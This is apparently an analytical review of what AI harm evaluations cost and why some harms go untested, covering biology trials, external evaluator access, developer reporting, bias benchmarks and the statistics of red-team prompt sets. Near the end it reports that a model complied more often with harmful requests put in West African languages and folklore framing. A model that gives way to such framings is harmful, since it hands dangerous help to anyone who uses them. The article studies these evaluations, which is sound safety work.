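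METR's post argues that skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a study, are scarcer than money. It compares the cost of the trial with that of two biology benchmarks, the Virology Capabilities Test (an estimated $0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million). It also says that most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model for the participants to use is straightforward.

The comparison is fair for the cost of building a test, but less so for the cost of reusing it. Running an existing benchmark on a new model costs little more than the model calls. A new trial needs new novices, because the previous ones have had up to 156 hours of practice. Adding a model to the list that participants can choose from is cheap, but researchers would need a separate group for each model to find out which one helped.

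Models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, often within months of a benchmark's release. A low score used to be good evidence that a model couldn't help much with a biological weapon, but a high score doesn't show that it can. Because a benchmark may provide reassurance for only a few months, it is more expensive than it first appears.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Seeing each other's forecasts might have caused some of this, so we can't tell how much the trial contributed.

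A study done on computers would not need a laboratory, but it might give a different answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models did significantly better than novices with only the internet and also outperformed experts. The tasks differed from those in the laboratory, so the studies don't contradict each other. But an evaluator who could afford only the computer study might well have concluded that models already give novices a great deal of practical help.

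### Measuring how long people take

Evaluators sometimes need people even when they are testing a model on its own. METR expresses an agent's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the agent completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR therefore needs to know how long people take on each task.

In announcing a new version of its tests, METR (2026) reported that 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person an estimated eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of them. The previous version had 14 such tasks, six of them with measured times, so the number of long tasks more than doubled while the number measured did not increase. By these estimates, one successful attempt at each of the 26 unmeasured tasks would take at least 208 hours of skilled work in total, and people who fail also have to be paid.

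In METR's public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the missing human completion times come from experts' estimates or from the checks METR does on its own tasks. Even the measured times are probably too long, according to the tracker, because the people tested know less about the task's background than someone doing similar work in a regular job.

The estimates for strong models are therefore imprecise. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. It also said that few tasks in the new version were too hard for the latest models. An evaluator testing whether an agent could work unsupervised for several days would need longer tasks, and timing each of those would cost even more.

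Starace and colleagues faced the same problem with PaperBench. They hired eight people who had or were working towards doctorates in machine learning, and gave them up to four weeks of part-time work. The eight attempted only four of the 20 papers, so the other 16 have no human comparison.

### Time before release

Developers often have little time to test a finished model. According to METR's post, the gap between the end of training and the planned release is typically days or a few weeks. The trial's laboratory sessions alone took eight weeks, so a developer couldn't have run it in that time even with unlimited money.

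In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, says the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and that staff and other groups had recently been given just days for their evaluations. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had days for o3. It also reports that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests, such as those for help with biological weapons, only on older and less capable models. In those tests, the company trains a model further on specialised data to see how dangerous it could become.

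OpenAI replied that automating its tests had made it more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that there was no agreed standard for tests that involve further training, and that it documented its methods openly. A former employee criticised it for testing intermediate versions of models, but OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the ones it released.

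The reply is reasonable for tests that a computer can run. Kapoor and colleagues cut the time for agent benchmarks from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. But automation doesn't speed up a person learning to grow cells. It also helps less when testers need to write a new test for something unexpected, as the weeks spent on each PaperBench marking scheme suggest. The comparison with GPT-4 is rough, since the six months and the few days may not cover the same work.

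METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, independently of model releases, and using them to check the quicker tests done at each release. This would remove the time pressure, but METR accepts that it makes sense only if a developer can still tighten a model's safeguards after release. A developer can't do that with a model that anyone can download and run themselves.

### Limits on outside evaluators

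Outside evaluators usually have less time than the developer's own staff. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed published reports and found that evaluators' access before release ranged from none to more than 20 working days. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also states that outsiders have rarely had access more than a few weeks before launch.

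A week may be enough to run an existing test, but it leaves little time to adapt the test to a new model, fix errors or repeat surprising results. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators may therefore miss a dangerous ability or report one that further checks would have ruled out.

An evaluation also depends on how much access evaluators have to the model. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read the responses, which sometimes include the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, they can examine everything and train the model further. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders often get only black-box access, and the developer decides whether they get any.

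Evaluators without early access have to test the public product. Its safety filters may hide what the underlying model can do, and request limits may prevent evaluators from collecting enough data. Large organisations run into request limits too. Starace and colleagues wanted to include Claude 3.7 Sonnet in their PaperBench results but couldn't finish the runs because of Anthropic's limits.

Some developers offer outside assessors more than the minimum. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that, for some models, organisations testing cyber and biological risks could use versions with and without safeguards, and that several organisations could read the model's reasoning. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, and says payment never depends on the results.

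OpenAI requires assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements, and it reviews and approves what they publish. It says the review and approval are meant to protect confidential information and ensure accuracy. Several organisations have published reports under these terms, but OpenAI could prevent a result from being published by withholding approval.

OpenAI has sometimes asked outsiders to review its most expensive tests rather than repeat them. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, it trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cyberattacks. Few organisations outside the large developers have the equipment and skills to do this, so outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results instead. OpenAI changed parts of the process in response. The review was useful, but it still relied on experiments that OpenAI had run.

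Access also burdens the developer, whose staff have to supervise the evaluators and protect trade secrets, and may have to delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can limit these burdens with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and a single member of staff who coordinates the work. They also argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the burdens, since companies already accept outside assessments voluntarily. This argument is less convincing, because a company that tolerates a few days of black-box testing would not necessarily gain from a month of white-box testing.

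### Which harms are expensive to test

These prices suggest a rough order, although some of them come from tests that don't measure harm and serve only as a guide.

| Kind of test | Example and price | Harms it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions | 500 questions: about $20 or less in model calls | Stereotypes, toxic text, false statements, harmful instructions |
| Agent tasks | GAIA: $7.80 to $2,829 per agent | Fraud, cyberattacks, leaks of private data |
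| Long technical tasks | PaperBench: about $9,300 per agent in fees and grading | Unsupervised AI research, escaping human control |
| Online experiment | 750 people for an hour: $11,000 to $15,000 | Persuasion, bad advice |
| Laboratory trial | Hong and colleagues: $1.9 million | Practical help with biological weapons |

The table doesn't include harms to institutions or the economy. To measure them, evaluators would have to follow many people or organisations for months or years, and none of these sources gives a price for doing so.

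The order matches some of the findings from coverage maps. Rauh and colleagues' map had the most evaluations for representation and toxicity, which evaluators can test with written questions. Studies of users were rare in every area.

But cost can't fully explain which harms go untested. Biological weapons are among the most expensive harms to test properly, yet evaluators have run a $1.9 million trial and built specialist benchmarks for them. An evaluator could write a few hundred prompts about non-consensual nudity or unfair market practices for very little money, but none of the benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues compared covered either.

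Cost seems to predict which kinds of test are run better than it predicts which harms are tested. For many harms, evaluators can afford a set of written questions, but the expensive study of what happens when people use the model is missing. This is true even in biology, where developers can ask every new model the same questions but the large trial has tested only models from mid-2025. The evidence for this pattern is thin because few evaluators publish their costs. Kapoor and colleagues note that even agent evaluations rarely report costs, although these vary widely.

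An expensive study also needs a willing funder. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, funded the biology trial together with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation.

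## Why some harms attract tests and others do not

Developers already have some of the information that their release reports leave out. A company knows roughly what it spent on training a model, and it can ask its contractors how many people labelled the data, in which countries and for what pay. Most developers don't publish these facts, and cost can hardly be the reason, because publishing them requires no laboratory or new benchmark.

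### What developers publish at release

The broadest evidence comes from a study that Reuel and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Between July and October 2025, they gathered what more than 50 developers had published at the release of 186 models, including system cards, blog posts and press releases. They scored each of their seven dimensions 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a benchmark score alone, and 3 for a result with enough detail for a reader to interpret it. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

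The table gives the share of release reports that contain nothing on each dimension. The averages follow from the study's quarterly scores.

| Dimension | Reports with nothing | Average score, all reports | Average score, leaving out silent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
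| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| Privacy | 83% | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Sensitive content includes hate speech, targeted violence and culturally offensive material. Developers cover it more often than any other harm on the list, but half the reports still omit it. Evaluators can test for it with written questions that cost a few dollars to run. Bias is just as cheap to test for, yet two thirds of the reports omit it.

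The figures for the two kinds of cost probably overstate how much developers report. Reuel and colleagues gave one point for technical details, such as chip type or running time, from which a reader could estimate the money or energy involved. A developer that listed its chips for other reasons would also have earned that point. The average for financial costs is low even when reports that omit the subject are excluded, which suggests that many of the points came from such details.

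No developer openly stated in any of the 186 reports that it had skipped an evaluation. Some of the missing results came out later, but by then many customers had already chosen a model. Fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared 18 months after the model, and environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large were six to 18 months late.

Averaged over all seven dimensions, Google's reports score 1.30, Meta's 1.18, OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51. The reports for three xAI models score zero on every dimension. BigScience, a European academic project with far less money than any of these companies, scores 0.86. Companies and nonprofits both average 0.56. If money were the main obstacle, we would expect the richest developers to report the most.

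These scores cover only part of each developer's safety testing. The seven dimensions leave out subjects such as biosecurity, so Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluations with METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute. A low score may mean that a developer neglects evaluation or that it has focused on other harms.

### Developers and outsiders compared

The study also covers 248 sources published after release, of which 211 contain only third-party results, 17 contain only developers' results, and 20 contain both. Third-party results average 2.64 for detail, compared with 0.77 for developers' results. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the third-party work is far more rigorous.

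The appendices show that the two averages treat omitted dimensions differently. A developer's release report scores zero on every dimension it omits, whereas a third-party study is scored only on the dimensions it evaluated. For example, no third party evaluated labour conditions, so that dimension has 186 scores for developers and none for third parties. If third-party studies had been treated the same way as developers' reports, each would have scored zero on it.

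One way to correct for this is to drop the developers' zeros. The release reports alone average 0.56 with the zeros and 1.70 without them. The published average of 0.77 probably also includes 191 results that developers published later, presumably on dimensions where they had something to report. Replacing 0.77 with 1.70 shrinks the gap to 2.64 from about 1.9 points to 0.9.

The other method is to give third-party evaluations zeros as well, as Reuel and colleagues do in their breakdown by developer. Third-party evaluations of Google's models then average 2.11, compared with 1.30 for Google's own reports. For Anthropic's models, the averages are 1.66 and 0.51.

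Third-party evaluations score higher than developers' own either way, though the gap is smaller than in the headline result. Part of the remaining difference may arise because the researchers required peer review for third-party papers but not for developers' press releases, and peer reviewers usually insist on a description of the method. The study's regression adjusts for the type of developer, its location, the year and whether the model is open, but not for this filter. The disparity also holds in only six of the seven dimensions, not all seven as stated in the main text. There are no third-party data on labour, so the estimate for that dimension is compatible with a large difference in either direction.

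Third parties don't always evaluate the harms that developers leave out. Anthropic's release reports score zero on environmental impact, and Reuel and colleagues found no third-party evaluation of it either. An outsider would need to know how much computing power the company used and where, and only the company and its suppliers can provide that information.

### Whether reporting is declining

Reuel and colleagues write that developers' reporting has declined over time, especially on environmental impact and bias. The overall average fell from 0.69 in the first quarter of 2024 to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025, but rose to 0.66 in the next quarter.

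Neither the fall nor the rise is very informative by itself. The low quarter has 22 models and the high one only 11, and developers' averages range from 0 to 1.30. If Google releases several models in one quarter and xAI several in the next, the average will drop even though neither company has changed its reporting habits. Comparing a company with its own past avoids this problem, so Meta's move from detailed to vague reporting on bias is better evidence than the industry average.

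Industry-wide reporting on bias is probably not in lasting decline. Its average rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025, the highest level since early 2023. Over the same period, environmental reporting fell from 0.27 to 0.18, and its levels in the three quarters of 2025 are the lowest since early 2022.

Reuel and colleagues date the drop in environmental reporting to the period after the third quarter of 2023, but the average had already fallen from 2.25 to 0.50 in the year before that. It rose to 0.79 by the end of 2024, then fell again. The politics of 2025 could explain this last fall, but not the first and largest one.

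### The reasons insiders give

To find out why developers report so little, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people in September and October 2025. They describe the interviewees as representatives of model developers, but list five from companies, two from nonprofits, two from universities and one from a civil society organisation. At most five, therefore, worked for a commercial developer.

The interviewers showed interviewees charts of the trends before asking what had caused them, and their question about barriers gave time, legal risk, damage to reputation and lack of resources as examples. The answers are therefore informed guesses about a pattern the interviewees had just seen, and they don't independently confirm it.

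Concern for reputation can lead a company to test for one harm and withhold results on another. A university researcher said that companies concentrate on toxic output because it fits how they already manage risks to their reputation, while bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to those risks. This matches the scores, in which sensitive content is the dimension that developers cover most. But an employee of another company said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies report nothing about it because they don't want to look bad.

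The company employee who described downplaying bias for political reasons also said that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." A third company employee also named regulation as a motive for testing, along with the wish to reduce risk.

Other interviewees pointed to practical obstacles. One said that meaningful evaluations don't exist for most of the seven dimensions and that designing new ones takes an enormous amount of time. Another, at a nonprofit, mentioned a lack of research staff. Environmental impact is hard to measure because emissions depend on where a data centre gets its electricity, and some companies that rent out computing power won't disclose even the data centre's postcode.

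Reuel and colleagues conclude that privacy and labour conditions go unreported because reliable methods are missing, but their own appendices give reason to doubt this. For labour, they list three established sets of standards, including the Oxford Internet Institute's Fairwork principles, that a developer could use to describe its data workers' pay and conditions. For privacy, they cite work from 2017 on detecting whether a record was in a model's training data, and from 2021 on extracting memorised text from a language model. Outsiders had produced 162 privacy results with methods of this sort.

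Those methods may be imperfect, but so are the tests of bias that developers do report. A company may also have a legal reason to avoid some tests, because extracting someone's private details or a copyrighted text from a model produces evidence about what the company trained it on. Reuel and colleagues suggest a similar worry when they discuss why developers rarely adopt standard forms for documenting their training data. None of the interviewees they quote says this about privacy tests, so the legal explanation remains a plausible guess.

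### The pull of ready-made tests

Once a developer decides to test for a harm, the easiest option is to run an existing test. Someone else has written and checked the items, and the developer can compare its model's score with those of rival models. In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Shieh and Monroe-White (2025) reviewed ten sets of evaluations that developers had published with their models: five from Anthropic, two each from Google and Meta, and one from OpenAI. Of the 23 evaluations of social bias or discrimination in these sets, 14 used public benchmarks.

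Winogender and WinoBias, two of the best-known tests of gender bias, began with a much narrower purpose. They came out of research in 2018 on coreference resolution, the task of working out whom or what a word refers to. A typical item mentions two people by occupation, such as a doctor and a nurse, and then uses "he" or "she". A program that tends to attach "she" to the nurse, even where nothing in the sentence supports that reading, is making a mistake that follows a stereotype. The items directly tested programs whose only task was to resolve pronouns.

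Evaluators still use the two pronoun tests, even though large language models do far more than resolve pronouns. Shieh and Monroe-White list both tests, along with BBQ, a large set of questions about stereotypes, as benchmarks that measure bias in today's models. Used this way, the pronoun tests are proxy tests, which are narrow tests whose results people take to represent a wider category of harm. Evaluators later applied the pairing of gender and occupation to image generators, asking for pictures of doctors or nurses and counting how many appear to be men or women.

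On the map by Rauh and colleagues, about 22 of the 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity measured bias through gender and occupation. This approach has also shaped how people explain representational harms. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an interview study with practitioners, includes its interview script. The script's first example of such a harm, for participants who needed one, is a model that calls a woman in health care a nurse and a man in the same position a doctor.

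Tests for stereotypes about jobs are worth having, but bias covers much more. Rauh and colleagues give the example of an image generator that produces only Christian churches when someone asks for "a house of worship". A test about nurses and doctors would not detect that. Most tests of job stereotypes also include only two genders, and Reuel and colleagues warn that such evaluations leave out non-binary people.

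Ready-made tests are also limited in how well they reflect ordinary use. Shieh and Monroe-White judge that 17 of the 23 evaluations either assume a hostile user or start from openly offensive or identity-laden material. Most people who use a chatbot just want help with something. They describe a prompt that asks for a story about a star student who mentors a struggling one. One model made John the star and Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico, the student in need of help. One such story is harmless enough, but harm appears when a model writes thousands of them and keeps giving the same part to the same groups. A test that grades one answer at a time can't detect that pattern.

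Their count of 17 is a judgement, since it includes evaluations that only partly fit the description, and several of the contrasting examples come from their own earlier research. The general point still holds, because anyone can see from BBQ's format that it doesn't resemble a request for a story.

Developers who borrow a test also inherit its maker's errors. Shieh and Monroe-White trace several of the toxicity tests to tools from rival companies. Meta used prompts generated by GPT-3, an OpenAI model. Anthropic used conversations labelled in part by OpenAI's moderation tool, and OpenAI used a benchmark that depends on a toxicity classifier from Google. Such classifiers can mistake a person's account of suffering racist abuse for abuse itself. If one classifier makes this mistake, it may affect several developers' results, and comparing those results won't reveal it.

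### Why practitioners leave published tests unused

People who evaluate products for a living are often less impressed by published tests. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 12 practitioners between June and August 2024. Six worked at large technology companies, three at AI start-ups, two at large companies in other industries and one at a nonprofit. Their work included measuring representational harms, in which a system demeans a social group, shows it in a worse light than others or fails to acknowledge that it exists.

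They knew many published tests, but no more than two participants used any one test. All 12 had rejected at least one because they doubted it would be useful.

Many participants doubted that the tests measured what they were supposed to. One had examined a dataset for detecting gender bias in hate-speech filters and found that many of its items merely contained words such as "woman" and had nothing to do with bias. Others kept finding mislabelled items, which made them distrust the rest of the benchmark. Half the participants were uncomfortable with any public benchmark, because a model may have been trained on the questions and answers.

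Participants' other common complaint was that published tests didn't fit their products. A team whose software answers questions at work needs examples of what can go wrong in an office, and a general list of racial stereotypes may contain none. Participants also struggled to interpret the scores. One said that "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem.

Some interviewees said they gave low priority to harms they had no clear way of fixing. This is understandable when time is short, but a team that measures only what it can fix won't learn how common the other harms are. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms*, an earlier account of evidently the same interviews, adds that some colleagues saw no point in measuring demeaning output because they thought current models were so unlikely to produce it, though they had little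 basis for that belief without a measurement.

Practitioners did not always use tests they considered good. One company had promised its customers not to send their data to outside tools. At another, a dataset's licence prohibited commercial use, so the team made its own version. Two participants said they built new tests because they had no time to search for existing ones. One reported pressure to develop new tests so that the company could claim abilities its competitors lacked.

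Teams write their own tests from the company's data instead of using published ones. Some write new items, inspired by a public benchmark, that no model can have seen. One organisation preferred the software engineering practice of requiring a product to pass a short list of cases before every release. Its evaluator wanted about 30 cases that must never fail, but it isn't obvious how to choose them from a benchmark with thousands of items.

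Tests of this kind rarely appear on a coverage map because companies keep them private. Some cells that look empty from outside may therefore contain a useful test that only one company can run, and outsiders cannot check how good it is.

The interviews also contain a little evidence about money. Participants accepted the time and money spent on repeated calls to a model as part of the job. Cost and speed put them off a test mainly when it had to run live alongside a product, where every delay affected customers.

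These findings show what problems exist, not how common they are. The researchers emailed 73 practitioners they didn't know and got one interview. Several people declined because of confidentiality agreements. Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that people who had run into trouble with published tests were probably more willing to talk. The interviewers also had a list of possible problems and asked about any that a participant hadn't raised, so the high counts for some complaints (11 of 12 for doubts about what a test measures) partly reflect the prompting. Coding the answers also involved judgement. In the earlier account, two participants mention weak commercial incentives, and in the later one, four do.

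The interviews are compatible with the review by Shieh and Monroe-White, in which most published evaluations of bias relied on public benchmarks. The difference may come from who the tests are for. A release report is for outsiders, who want a number they recognise and can compare, whereas a product team wants to know what will go wrong for its own customers. If that is the explanation, the public record contains mostly the tests that practitioners trust least, and the ones they rely on stay inside the company. Nobody has checked this by comparing one company's internal tests with its published ones.

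### What draws outside researchers

Academics and other outsiders also have reasons to prefer some tests to others, even though they have no product to sell. They turn first to famous models. Reuel and colleagues found the most third-party evaluations for American models, followed by Chinese ones. On sensitive content alone, they count 134 results for Alibaba's models, 127 for Google's and 101 for Anthropic's, but three for Amazon's and one for those from G42, in the United Arab Emirates. Alibaba had ten releases in the sample and G42 had one, which is too small a gap to explain a more than hundredfold difference in results.

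Testing popular models more makes some sense, because a fault in a model with hundreds of millions of users can hurt more people. But customers of a less popular model may have no test results to consult if its developer publishes none either. Reuel and colleagues admit that their way of choosing models favoured well-known ones, so the real imbalance could be larger than they measured.

Outsiders also concentrate on a few harms. Of 2,719 third-party results in the study, 1,388 (51%) concern sensitive content. This share partly reflects how results are counted, since a leaderboard that runs one test on 30 models can contribute 30 results. Each source contributed about 12 on average. Being able to get many results from one test also helps explain researchers' choices. A researcher who builds a benchmark from a set of prompts and scores the answers automatically can compare many models in a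 single paper, while a year spent studying the people who label data for one company produces a single case. Later authors can also cite the benchmark whenever they test a new model.

Such work on labour does exist. Reuel and colleagues cite research on the psychological effects of moderating content, but don't count it because they collected evaluations of particular models, and researchers who study moderators can seldom tell which model the moderators' work went into.

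English has a similar advantage. Harvey and colleagues spoke to several practitioners who evaluated systems in English even though they lived in countries where it isn't the main language. One, a researcher at a nonprofit, spoke a European language with little digital text and considered writing a test in it, but decided against it because few others were likely to use the test. A test that nobody adopts brings few citations and no scores to compare, so people have less reason to write one, and the next evaluator working in that language has nothing to reuse.

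This is one person's decision, and most other evidence on researchers' motives is indirect. We can see which tests researchers publish, but the same pattern could arise because funders want certain topics, reviewers like comparisons between models, or researchers use the models and languages they know. Bo and colleagues' survey on the barriers to studies with people covers only one part of this question.

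### Money, method and willingness

Each of the three explanations implies something we can check. If money were the deciding factor, cheap tests would be common and rich developers would report the most. If methods were missing, outsiders would also have few results. If developers were unwilling, they would leave out facts they already have or stop reporting things they used to report.

Labour conditions and financial costs fit the last description best. A developer can report on these using records and perhaps a few questions to its contractors, without any new science. Companies may have good reasons to keep their costs secret from competitors, but doing so is still a choice. Environmental impacts mostly fit the description too. Developers published much more about them in 2022 than in 2025, so at least some developers know how to report them, although suppliers' secrecy about data centres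 is an obstacle.

Half of all release reports do not cover sensitive content, even though tests for it are plentiful and nearly free, so neither cost nor a lack of methods can explain much of this gap. Some developers may have tested for it without publishing the results, and others may expect the companies that build products on their models to do the testing.

Many public tests for bias exist, but practitioners' complaints suggest that many are poor or don't fit the product. Better methods would probably lead to more testing, except where a company plays down bias for political reasons. It is hard to say whether they would do the same for privacy. Methods for testing privacy exist and outsiders use them, which counts against the explanation that Reuel and colleagues prefer, but no interviewee has convincingly explained why 83% of reports contain nothing about privacy.

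Money matters most for studies that follow real users or whole institutions for months, which are missing in every category. It also matters for small organisations without research staff, and for languages where evaluators would have to hire native speakers to write and check every item. Even in these cases, lack of money is only one of the causes. The industry found $1.9 million for a trial on biological weapons, but nothing in these sources suggests that anyone has offered a similar sum to study stereotypes in stories for schoolchildren.

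These conclusions rest on 22 interviews and on documents that developers chose to publish. A new legal duty to disclose would be a much better test of whether developers lack methods or are withholding information. If they began to report on data workers within months of such a rule, the methods must already have been available. If they published only vague statements, comparing those with outsiders' work would show which explanation was right.

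## Breadth against depth under a fixed number of tests

A developer that is willing to test for a harm and has a good method still has to decide how many prompts to use, since a fixed total must be divided among categories of harm. To choose between testing many categories lightly and a few in depth, the developer needs to know what a given number of prompts can establish. The simplest case is a test in which the model never fails.

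### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model fails on a share p of the requests in some category. It passes any one prompt with probability 1 − p, so it passes all n prompts in a test with probability (1 − p)^n. A model that fails 1% of the time would pass all 100 prompts in a test 37% of the time, so a clean result on 100 prompts is poor evidence against a failure rate of 1%. The same model would pass all 300 prompts in a longer test only about 5% of the time.

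By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of n randomly sampled prompts produces a harmful response, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful responses is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For more than about 30 prompts this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial had. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug-safety staff also apply it to subgroups, such as one age group, where n is the number of patients in the subgroup. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact formula because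 it works for other levels of confidence. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99% bound of about 4.6/n.

The bound is the highest failure rate consistent with the result, and the true rate may be much lower. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates it for AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all 520 could still fail on up to 0.57% of such requests, or one in 174. A developer that reports no failures could publish this figure without running more tests.

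The error bar that evaluators usually calculate is useless when a test finds no failures. Its formula multiplies the observed failure rate by the observed pass rate, so it gives zero, as if the result were certain. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to show that such error bars are also too narrow for small tests in general. Even with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, which are just as easy to compute. The exact method, which gives the zero-failure bound, is safe, but its intervals are somewhat too wide.

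The zero-failure bound holds only if the prompts are independent and representative of what users send, and the grader recognises every failure. Real tests rarely meet all these conditions, but the ideal case is still the best place to start.

### One category or forty

Suppose an evaluator has 12,000 prompts and 40 harm categories, each of which will receive ten million requests after release. The table compares two ways to allocate the prompts, assuming the model never fails.

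| | All 12,000 prompts on one category | 300 prompts on each of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the failure rate in a tested category | 0.025% | 1% |
| Failures this allows in ten million requests | 2,500 | 100,000 |
| Categories with no bound at all | 39 | 0 |

If all 40 categories come out clean, the broad test supports a stronger conclusion than a limit of 100,000 failures per category. The 12,000 prompts together limit the average failure rate across the categories to 0.025%, or about 100,000 failures in total over 400 million requests. Those failures could all be in one category, but the result is not compatible with 100,000 in every category.

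Breadth therefore makes sense if failures in the different categories are about equally bad. Depth is better when failures in one category would be so much worse than the rest that lowering its limit from 100,000 to 2,500 matters more than learning anything about the other 39. Evaluators can also test broadly without splitting prompts equally, by giving some categories more prompts or moving prompts between categories as results come in.

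The broad test is harder to interpret if only some categories show no failures. If the true failure rate were 1% in all 40 categories, about two would still show no failures in 300 prompts by chance. A developer that published only the categories without failures would be presenting chance results as evidence of safety. Small samples also make improvement hard to detect. Kaur calculates that an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting that a new version fails on 0.5% of requests where the old one failed on 1%.

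Even the whole budget may be too small to provide much evidence about very rare failures. Kaur measures evidence by how far it should shift the odds between two possible failure rates, one half the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 300 prompts without a failure shift the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of 4.5. If they are 0.01% and 0.005%, all 12,000 prompts without a failure shift the odds by a factor of only 1.8. Yet a failure rate of 0.01% would mean 1,000 failures in ten million requests.

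Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as a practical ceiling and calculates that, for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, a test of that size with no failures could not even double the odds. Nobody knows whether help with biological weapons or any other harm is that rare, and Kaur doesn't claim that it is. But if it might be, adding questions to a benchmark is a poor use of money, and a safety claim has to rest on other kinds of evidence.

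### Fourteen prompts per language

Many tests are far smaller than either option in the table. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, in English and four West African languages. It used 14 prompts per language, covering four categories of harm: physical harm, poisons, violence against a particular target, and harmful requests presented as history or folklore. The model refused about 90% of the prompts in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a language with roughly two million speakers.

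A test with 14 prompts per language could not have shown that the model was safe in Igala, for example. Even if the model had refused all 14 prompts in one of these languages, the upper bound on its failure rate would still have been 19%. (The rule of three gives 21%, because the approximation is rough for so few prompts.) An even split would put three or four prompts in each harm category, and even if the model refused all four, its failure rate could still be as high as 53%.

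A small test can still reveal a large problem, because many failures among a few prompts are unlikely to be luck. The published percentages are approximate, but they correspond to about 13 refusals out of 14 in English and five in Igala. If the prompts were independent, chance would produce so large a gap less than 1% of the time. The order of the four languages is much less certain. Eight refusals out of 14, roughly the result for Yoruba, are compatible with a true refusal rate from 29% to 82%, and five out of 14 with a rate from 13% to 65%. Faruna reads the order as a sign that refusals weaken where training data are scarce. That may well be right, but 14 prompts per language are too few to establish it, or to establish Faruna's claim that the drop was similar in all four harm categories.

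Faruna acknowledges that the test covers one version of one model and that 14 prompts are too few for thorough coverage. The paper suggests at least 50 per language, spread over eight to ten categories. If none of the 50 prompts produced a failure, the bound for the language would fall to 5.8%, but each category would have only five or six prompts, so its bound would be around 40%.

Faruna also points out a weakness in the grading. A program looked for English phrases such as "I cannot" and counted an answer without them as compliance unless it was very short. It could therefore mistake a refusal written in Yoruba for a harmful answer, which would exaggerate the gap between the languages. Such mistakes can't explain the whole result, because Faruna describes one harmful answer in each of the four languages. The prompts reflect one researcher's knowledge of the languages, and Faruna says native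 speakers should review them.

The gap is harder to interpret because the English prompts ask for harmful information directly, whereas the others wrap the request in a culturally familiar story, such as a scene with a traditional ruler. Some of the extra compliance may come from the story rather than the language. Faruna calls language the dominant factor but gives no refusal rates for the same stories in English. The paper also defines its summary measure as the share of English refusals that the model loses in another language, which would be 0.61 for Igala, but the published 0.55 is the difference between the refusal rates of 90% in English and 35% in Igala.

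### Why 300 prompts can count as fewer

Evaluators often write a few dozen templates and produce many prompts from each by changing the details. If a model sees through one version of a template, it will probably see through the others, so the tenth version adds less information than the first. Statisticians describe the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

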